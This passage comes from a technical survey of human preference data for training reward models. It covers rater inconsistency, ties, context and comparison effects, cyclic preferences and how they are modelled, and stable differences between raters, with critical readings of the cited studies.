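Many of the inconsistent pairs aren't evidence of unstable preferences. Of the 136 in PRISM, all but one had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, people may have had good reason to score the different responses differently. PluriHarms assessed one prompt as more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs of prompts. On those four pairs, 27% of the 392 ratings, or about 106, gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. The framing analysis treats these ratings as consistent, yet they are among the 240 counted as inconsistent.

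The best evidence in PRISM is 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read the cases to sort them.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference built on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
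| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all judgements, because the analysis left out repeats with similar scores. It also depends heavily on how the researchers coded the cases. They called a case a non-attitude mainly if they couldn't imagine having a stable preference about that kind of content, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges went into that category. They cite the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, but content was one of the criteria for assigning the category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

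Some of the 44 may come from a single screen rather than from repeats over time. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM shows two responses from the same model together, and for a prompt like "Hello" these can be identical. Giving identical responses different scores would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that an opinion had changed.

### Wording and harm verdicts

In PluriHarms, three of the seven pairs were requests that the researchers considered the same but worded differently. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

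The rate was 24% for the reactor prompts, 22% for a pair about security research and 5% for a pair about executives' education. The first reactor prompt also scored 15 points higher on average, so people may have seen a real difference. The security prompts had nearly equal averages, which makes them better evidence that individual ratings were unstable. On the four pairs that did differ in harm, 7.9% of ratings scored the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

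The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This uses another measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeats. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, it is

(variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance in random groups of that rater's scores).

Raters below the median on this ratio scored prompts 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. But careful judgement can also produce a high ratio. On prompts about self-harm, a rater who gives a safety question 20 and a request for methods 90 gets a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt 80.

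The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the dividing line. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two, 28 verdicts or 18.7%. With such small panels, some borderline verdicts would also flip by chance, and recomputing the verdicts with a random half of the raters would show how many.

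Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer error model, with settings for each rater and item, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that errors in one direction don't average out. Only the second point depends on the harm results. To the objection that raters were inattentive, they reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. Inattention is therefore an incomplete explanation, but it could still explain many odd scores on greetings.

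Others object that checking is expensive, that current methods work well enough, or that human feedback is becoming less important. The researchers answer that repeating a few items would be affordable, that averaging can't remove systematic effects, and that safety training and personalization still use human judgements. They concede that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in RLHF data, or whether filtering them out improves a reward model.

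### Letting raters call a tie

A "no preference" button gives raters an alternative to guessing. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper. With s = exp(r) as before, the probabilities are

p(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + θ s(B))

p(tie) = (θ² − 1) s(A) s(B) / [(s(A) + θ s(B)) (θ s(A) + s(B))].

θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more likely. One interpretation is that a rater reports a preference only if the perceived gap, including error, is larger than ln θ. If θ = 2 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

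If the developer removes the button and raters break ties at random, then with θ = 3 a real gap of 1 produces a fitted gap of 0.77, and a real gap of 4 produces one of 3.51. The fitted gap never falls short of the real one by more than ln((θ + 1/θ)/2), which is about 0.51 here. Forced ties therefore distort large gaps less than slips do, because slips cap the fitted gap.

Liu, Ge and Zhu correct for this loss during training. They also found that language models trained with the tie formula did better than those trained with the ordinary one, but the ties in that experiment came from other language models because human data with ties were scarce. They infer that human ties are common because reward models give nearly equal scores to many pairs in an Anthropic dataset, but firm disagreement between raters would also produce nearly equal scores.

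Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep the Bradley-Terry formula and change the labels instead. A label z is 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better and 0.5 for a tie, with values in between for "slightly better". The loss for a score gap g is

L = −z log σ(g) − (1 − z) log σ(−g).

In World 2, the 40 raters with a firm preference would give a label of 1 and the other 60 would give 0.5. The average label is 0.7, so the fitted gap is still 0.85. But the variance of a single label falls from 0.21 to 0.06 because those 60 raters no longer choose at random, so the developer needs only about two-sevenths as many judgements for the same precision.

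The method assumes that labels on any scale average to the share of the population that prefers A. To encourage this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Raters then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

Their experiments used labels simulated from a larger reward model, so the assumption held by design. The table shows accuracy on a separate benchmark.

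| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. In a second experiment with a fixed number of records, raising the share of ties from zero to 75% made no consistent difference on this benchmark. When every record was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

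Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao-Kupper model needlessly complicated, because developers have to choose θ and a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Neither method solves the problem for the message to the grieving friend. A rater who finds the answers incomparable would call A and B a tie, and would do the same for A+ and B. Both methods still give each answer a single score, so B again ends up midway between A and A+. With graded labels, the fitted probabilities remain 0.79 and 0.66.

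## Evaluation that changes with the occasion or the comparison

A rater can see two answers clearly every time and still have no fixed ranking, either because the rater's criterion shifts between occasions or because an answer's value depends on the answer beside it. People call both "context", but only the second can produce a cycle on a single occasion, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

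Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet, and a rater would score three answers like this:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

With a shifting criterion, the rater judges by one column at a time, using accuracy on 40% of occasions, brevity on 35% and friendliness on 25%. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, so p(A,B) = 0.75. Similarly, p(B,C) = 0.65 and p(C,A) = 0.60. The majority choices form a cycle, as they did for Jim's adviser, but the rater has a transitive order on each occasion. The left-hand side of the triangle inequality is 0.75 + 0.65 − 0.40 = 1, which is the upper limit.

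With a comparison effect, the rater considers all three criteria and picks the answer that wins on more of them. A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The rater makes these same three choices every time, so the left-hand side is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and no mixture of transitive orders can explain the choices.

A developer can remove the first cycle by recording the criterion, because the choices made with accuracy in mind fit a single ranking. An unrecorded criterion is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduced the idea and tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Recording the criterion would not help with the comparison effect, because the rater there uses the same criteria throughout.

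*DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural model of choice, writes comparison effects as a sum. An option's value in a set is its value alone, plus a term for each other option present, plus a term for each pair of other options, and so on. With two answers on the screen, the score gap becomes

v(A) − v(B) + [v(A; B) − v(B; A)],

where v(A; B) is what B's presence adds to A's value. The part in brackets can be different for every pair, which is why cycles are possible.

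### Decoys and dinnerware

The best-known comparison effect involves a decoy. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the design that Joel Huber and his coauthors introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable brands. Another group also sees a third brand, the decoy, which is worse than the first but not worse than the second. If adding the decoy raises the first brand's share, psychologists call the result an attraction effect. Suppose the two brands split 50 to 50 on their own, and 4% of people choose the decoy when it is added. Luce's axiom then predicts 48% for each of the original brands, whereas an attraction effect might give the first 58% and the second 38%.

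*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines the compromise effect as what happens when adding a third option makes one of the original two look like the middle choice. *DeepHalo* represents this with a term for the joint effect of two rival options. The effect therefore needs at least three options and can't occur when a rater sees only two answers.

The attraction effect replicates well only under certain conditions. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. They typically found no effect when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photo. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* also calls the effect robust for numeric options but rare in people when options are visual. *Re-evaluating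 the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* considers the distinction between numeric and perceptual options superficial, though it agrees that results with perceptual options have been inconsistent and sometimes reversed. Huber and his coauthors replied to the failed replications that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference already. Both conditions are hard to guarantee when the options are paragraphs of text, so the effect is probably a minor concern for reward modeling.

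People can judge the same options differently when they see them together than when they see them alone. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for less when people see one option at a time. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favorably than 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, plus a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, the preference reversed. Without a comparison, broken pieces are easy to notice, but it is hard to judge whether 31 pieces is a lot.

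*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference talk, reports a 403-person replication of Hsee's work. The table gives the effect size in separate evaluation, in standard deviations.

| Hsee's study | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Study 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Study 4 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The surprising preference for less appeared in all three. The replication gave weaker support to the seemingly obvious finding that people prefer more when they see both options.

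Raters usually see two answers, while a user usually sees one. An answer with 31 sound tips and a few bad ones might therefore win the comparison and still disappoint the user. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had annotators rate each answer on a five-point scale and then state a preference. The difference in ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. When the ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparison thus seems to add finer distinctions more often than it reverses a judgement. But this is a weak test of Hsee's effect, because the annotators could see both answers while rating.

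### Preferences built on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, using whichever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Ghafouri and colleagues give two classic signs of this. People may choose one option but rate the other higher, and they choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is reworded as a "10% mortality rate".

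A constructed preference reveals what the rater was weighing when they chose. It isn't an error, because the rater had no earlier preference to misreport, but it isn't a fixed taste either, because a different question could have led to a different choice. Suppose a rater picks answer A 80% of the time when asked which answer is better, but 40% of the time when asked which one they would send to a friend. If a developer uses each question half the time, A wins 60% of the comparisons, a figure that depends on the mix of questions as much as on the rater.

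Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. They object to this when the person has no preference, or when choices depend on features that a reward model shouldn't learn, such as wording (as in their PluriHarms results) or presentation order. Developers can also try to influence how people form their preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training and differently worded questions can steer people toward a particular way of judging, with "Which path do you prefer?" as the neutral control.

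Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped for the other. Each of 50 participants chose the answer they preferred and then explained why. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

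Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences helps create them. The experiment suggests that people hold these choices loosely, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose differently. The second page displayed one answer without a label, so to notice and report the swap, participants had to remember the text and be willing to object. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some gave reasons that matched their original choice without reporting anything wrong.

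### Order and length

Wang and colleagues found what may be a small order effect. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks, the first in 36.5%, and neither in the rest. The second answer may have made a stronger impression because it was more recent, or better language models may have written more of the second answers. In separate ratings, annotators scored the second answer as more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. That fits the quality explanation, although order could have influenced these ratings too. Even if order caused the whole difference in preferences, it would add only ln(41.6/36.5), or about 0.13, to the score gap.

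Length may matter more. In the comparisons that *PRIMEAPE* (2026) collected to test AI judges in several languages, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. The benchmark can't show how much of this comes from a preference for length itself, because longer answers may also contain more useful content.

Developers can randomize the order of answers so that a constant order effect favors neither one. They can't do this with length, because it is part of the answer and affects its score. But a reward model may favor long answers even if its raters didn't. When Wu randomly reversed half the labels in a dataset, which removed all information about preference, the correlation between length and the learned reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

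### Scoring pairs instead of answers

A single score can't represent a cycle of preferences. For groups in which each person has a strict ranking, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward model can match all the majority choices as long as they contain no cycle.

A pairwise preference model avoids the problem by taking two answers as input and predicting which one wins. However, comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 190 predictions, and a prediction may change when the answers swap places. The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only one pass per answer. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers, x and y, the score for A against B is

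s(A,B) = x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B),

and p(A,B) = σ(s(A,B)). Swapping A and B only changes the sign, a property called skew symmetry, so the order of the answers has no effect on the prediction. If y = 1 for every answer, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Each answer can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the same point, and the score for A against B is then the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A to B. If the arrows for A, B and C are spaced 120 degrees apart in that direction, each answer scores 0.87 against the next. This produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

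Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cyclic choices. It predicted all of them correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each option a single score can reach at most 67%, because no ranking can match more than two of the three choices in a cycle. But the researchers built these cycles from AI ratings, not human choices, by switching the criterion from pair to pair. A model given the criterion for each pair could therefore have predicted the choices without representing cyclic preferences.

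The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, raising accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues then used it to train language models and had an AI judge compare their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of training, the general preference model led to higher win rates than Bradley-Terry in all four settings, but lower ones in all four after a correction for length. In the first setting, the win rate was 45.6% with the general preference model and 42.1% with Bradley-Terry before the correction, and 36.1% and 40.0% after it. The language models trained with the general preference model gave longer answers in every setting, by 65% in one case, so much of its advantage may come from length.

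### Training toward an equilibrium

Even a perfect pairwise model doesn't settle which answer to give, since every answer in a cycle loses to another. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback as a solution. As Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, two systems answer the same prompt and each tries to give the preferred answer. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither system can do better by changing its answers alone. Apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting system, the objective is

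max over π, min over π′, of p(π, π′),

where π and π′ are the two systems and p(π, π′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π.

For the carpet answers with a shifting criterion, the equilibrium gives A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. Every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against this mix. For A, the calculation is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same number of comparisons of each pair would instead score A highest. With a small β, the optimized system would give A almost every time, even though the rater chooses C over A 60% of the time.

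The equilibrium gives the best answer for the criterion the rater has in mind only 34.5% of the time, less than the 40% from always giving A. A system that knew the criterion could give the best answer every time. For the rater with the comparison effect, there is no missing criterion to learn, and the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one system is enough to find such an equilibrium, because the game is the same for both players. Its method, self-play preference optimization, samples several answers from the system, compares them, and rewards each by its share of wins. If A, B and C start out equally common, A wins most often and becomes more common. C then wins more often because it beats A. The shares may keep cycling, but their average over many rounds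 approaches the equilibrium.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks. When they combined groups with different preferences so that the overall preferences were cyclic, self-play consistently found the equilibrium mix, while training with a reward model always settled on a single option.

Pásztor and colleagues point out that random answers are undesirable where people need consistency. In their alternative, one system answers first, and a second sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the game between them always has a solution in which neither system randomizes. In experiments with language models, the second system's answers beat those from both ordinary RLHF and Nash learning, and the first system did about as well as Nash learning.

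### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that the general preference model, with two numbers per answer, can't represent a cycle together with a fourth answer that beats all three. In the picture with arrows, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, but three answers in a cycle always span more than half a turn. Longer lists of numbers can represent some such cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed length works for every cycle.

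Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A,B),

where c is the general preference model's score for the pair. A large enough r puts the fourth answer above the others while c represents the cycle. On artificial data with this structure, the hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the general preference model. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, using the better version of each model where there were two.

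| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains of about one point aren't strong evidence that the data contain cycles. When Huang and colleagues removed individual design features from the hybrid, its average changed by similar amounts, from −1.1 to +0.6 points. Their theory also requires the cyclic part to average to zero, but they found that it didn't, and they acknowledged that it may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

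To train language models, they combined the hybrid with self-play and a schedule for weighting its two parts. In the first round, the ordinary score has double weight and the cyclic part has no weight, and the weights then move gradually toward equality. With the smaller preference model, this reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points above the hybrid without the schedule. The judge was again an AI model, so the result doesn't show that the cyclic part captures anything about people.

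### Are there cycles in human votes?

One objection to all these methods is that cycles in human preferences may be too rare to matter, or may appear only because researchers pool different people and prompts. Birnbaum estimated that only about 1 to 3% of people had cyclic preferences in ordinary choices between gambles.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008).

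The excess is probably real but tiny. Using a single score for each model lost 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. For comparison, a fair coin toss carries one bit. Xing also notes that pooling votes across prompts and people can create cyclic patterns. For example, one AI model may beat another on coding prompts and lose to it on poetry, without anyone having a cyclic preference about answers to either kind of prompt.

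Xing's explanation is that people notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, and B over C 88% of the time. Most people choose the more valuable option in every pair, so there is no cycle, but the odds rule fails. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley-Terry model puts B about 0.12 above A because B wins more comparisons overall. The log odds can therefore have a cyclic part even when the majority choices are transitive, a distinction that *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also draws.

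Researchers have found clearer cycles in AI judges, but these are not evidence about people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a bias toward answers in one position as a key cause. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. They picked whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tested whether Bradley-Terry noise could explain the cycles. Such noise would produce cycles mostly among closely ranked items, and their share of all triples would fall as the number of items grew. But the share stayed roughly constant. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such cycles to a mixture of coherent orders, the explanation Regenwetter and colleagues gave for people.

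The objection is largely right about the evidence so far. In 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The human votes that contain a cyclic component pool many people and prompts, and the most dramatic test results come from cycles that researchers constructed.

Pooling raters' choices doesn't make a single score correct. Pásztor and colleagues show that when three groups of raters hold Condorcet's three orders, and each group is less than half the total, the majority preferences form a cycle. In that case, learning which group a user belongs to would be more useful than training a system to mix its answers at random.

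## Raters who want different things

Rater heterogeneity means stable differences between raters' preferences. Suppose a user asks for tips on sleeping better, and raters repeatedly compare a detailed answer with a short one. One rater always picks the detailed answer, and another always picks the short one. Both raters understand the instructions and the two answers, but they want different things, as in World 4.

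Two other kinds of disagreement can look the same in the data. In the first, raters interpret "helpful" differently. A student asks for the solution to a homework problem, and one answer gives the solution while the other gives hints. One rater thinks "helpful" means doing what the student asked, and another thinks it means helping the student learn. If the instructions defined "helpful", the raters would agree.

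In the second case, raters differ in skill. A user asks for 17 × 24. One answer gives 408, and the other gives 398 with neat but faulty working. Two raters both want the correct answer, but one checks the arithmetic and the other trusts the working.

These disagreements can be as stable as a difference in taste. If 70% of raters always spot the faulty working and 30% never do, all the variation is between people, as in World 4. To tell the three apart, a developer has to change the task, by clarifying the instructions or showing raters the correct answer, and check whether the raters still disagree.

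*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly counts disagreement as noise if it comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups both preferences and errors under annotator factors, and separately classifies variation as systematic or random. That classification can't reliably separate preferences from errors, because an unskilled rater's errors may be systematic.

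Raters' stated reasons help only a little in explaining why they disagree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters said whether they chose an answer because it was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. The link between these reasons and agreement was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Raters who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often, so some disagreement probably comes from indecision rather than firm preferences.

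### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair chose an answer or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair scored both answers from 1 to 5. Annotators favored different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

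The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the task is within the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
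| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their findings are good evidence that minority votes aren't all mistakes, but weaker evidence that people's preferences differ in stable ways. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and their classifications agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Someone who picked the short answer about necklaces might pick the long one tomorrow, as in World 3. When a request is unclear, raters may have guessed differently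 about what the user meant.

Standard reward models didn't detect the disagreement. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, it still scored them 1.34 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap identifies a divided pair. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Developers often train on the majority label alone, but training on every label didn't help.

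### Experts and crowdworkers

Two of the four labels on each MultiPref pair come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two pools on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Counting a tie as a verdict, the pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, and they picked opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

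These figures could arise even if both pools wanted the same things. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, has an 82% chance of picking the same answer in each pair. Ignoring ties, two annotators both pick that answer with probability 0.67 and both pick the other with probability 0.03. Among pairs where both pools are unanimous, the pools would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time, as often as in MultiPref. To find out how much depends on the pool, one could split the same four labels at random into two groups of two and compare how often those groups pick opposite winners. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs, so chance could plausibly explain much of the disagreement between pools.

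Jha has some evidence that experts and crowdworkers really do judge differently. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. But the two groups could differ in skill rather than taste, since experts may notice errors that crowdworkers miss.

Both pools ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order, and the two pools in MT-Bench also agreed on their ranking. Item-level disagreements largely cancel when averaged over thousands of comparisons, but the identical rankings were also partly luck. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points, and two neighboring models were 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the MultiPref pairs, the two pools' rankings differed 28% of the time. The estimated chance that the rankings differ is 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty, if the models are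 spread evenly over the same range of win rates. Jha expects reward models to inherit the item-level differences because they train on individual labels, but did not test this.

Most public datasets can't be used for such comparisons. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same answers. HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement and originally came with combined scores and no annotator identities. Zhang and colleagues have since released the individual labels.

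To study stable preferences, researchers also need to know which labels came from the same person, and they need many labels from each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests personalized reward models, uses two datasets with opposite limitations. After filtering, PRISM has 1,287 people with about six conversations each, while a set of Reddit summaries has about 3,750 labeled pairs per person but only 40 people.

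### Why anonymous pairs are not enough

More data doesn't solve the problem if each rater judges only one pair and the records are anonymous. Suppose half of all raters prefer longer answers and the other half prefer shorter ones equally strongly. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses opposite preferences like these to prove that such data can't identify the mix of preference types in a population.

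Uneven splits are ambiguous too. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores, and a developer wants to know which answer has the higher average score. Both populations below choose A 70% of the time.

| Population | p(A,B) | Average gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 80% have a gap of 1.95, and 20% have a gap of −10 | 0.70 | −0.44 |

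In the second population, most people moderately prefer A but a minority strongly prefers B, so B has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

Even two labels known to come from the same person help distinguish stable preferences from random choices. Someone who consistently prefers long answers will tend to pick them on both prompts, while someone who chooses at random will match their first choice only half the time. Shirali and colleagues use these paired labels to estimate how much the score gap varies between raters. With this variance, they approximately correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

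### Choosing among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues show that a single choice per person can be enough if people choose among three answers. The "ternary preferences" in their title are these three-way choices, not choices between two answers with a tie button.

Suppose half the raters give a short, a medium and a long answer scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. The raters still split evenly on each pair. But when they pick their favorite of the three, 44% choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get a third.

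The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough across answers, and that people's tastes are unrelated to which answers they see. It also requires an unlimited number of people.

With only one choice per person, we still can't tell whether the types are different people or the same people on different occasions. If everyone wanted long answers half the time and short ones the other half, the shares would again be 44%, 12% and 44%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises what it calls a more basic question, whether disagreement reflects persistent differences, a missing "no preference" option, or both.

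Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, the first two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. The table shows how accurately the trained language models predicted each type's preferences.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Groups inferred from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
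| Groups inferred from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Groups known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third answer helped the two opposite types, but their accuracy remained far below what was possible when the groups were known. Type 3 did slightly worse than with one model for everyone.

### Throwing away disagreement

Using the data well can be difficult even if a developer knows every rater's type. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one person of each type labels every pair. They want a DPO-style loss that is consistent, meaning that minimizing it with enough data yields the system with the highest average reward.

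One such loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. To see why this works, suppose two types have gaps of 3 and −1 in favor of A. They both choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both choose B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are about 7.39 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 2, the sum of the two gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap of 1.

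The method ignores the other 71% of cases, where the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss in the class they study must ignore such cases. This can waste nearly all the data. If ten types each independently have an equal chance of picking either answer, they all agree on only one pair in 512.

In an experiment with three simulated types of rater who preferred different lengths, the agreement-only loss raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the result shows the method's benefit without the effect of discarding data.

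Their practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data and is consistent if each type's rewards can be learned, but the developer must train and store several reward models.

### Rewards for individuals and groups

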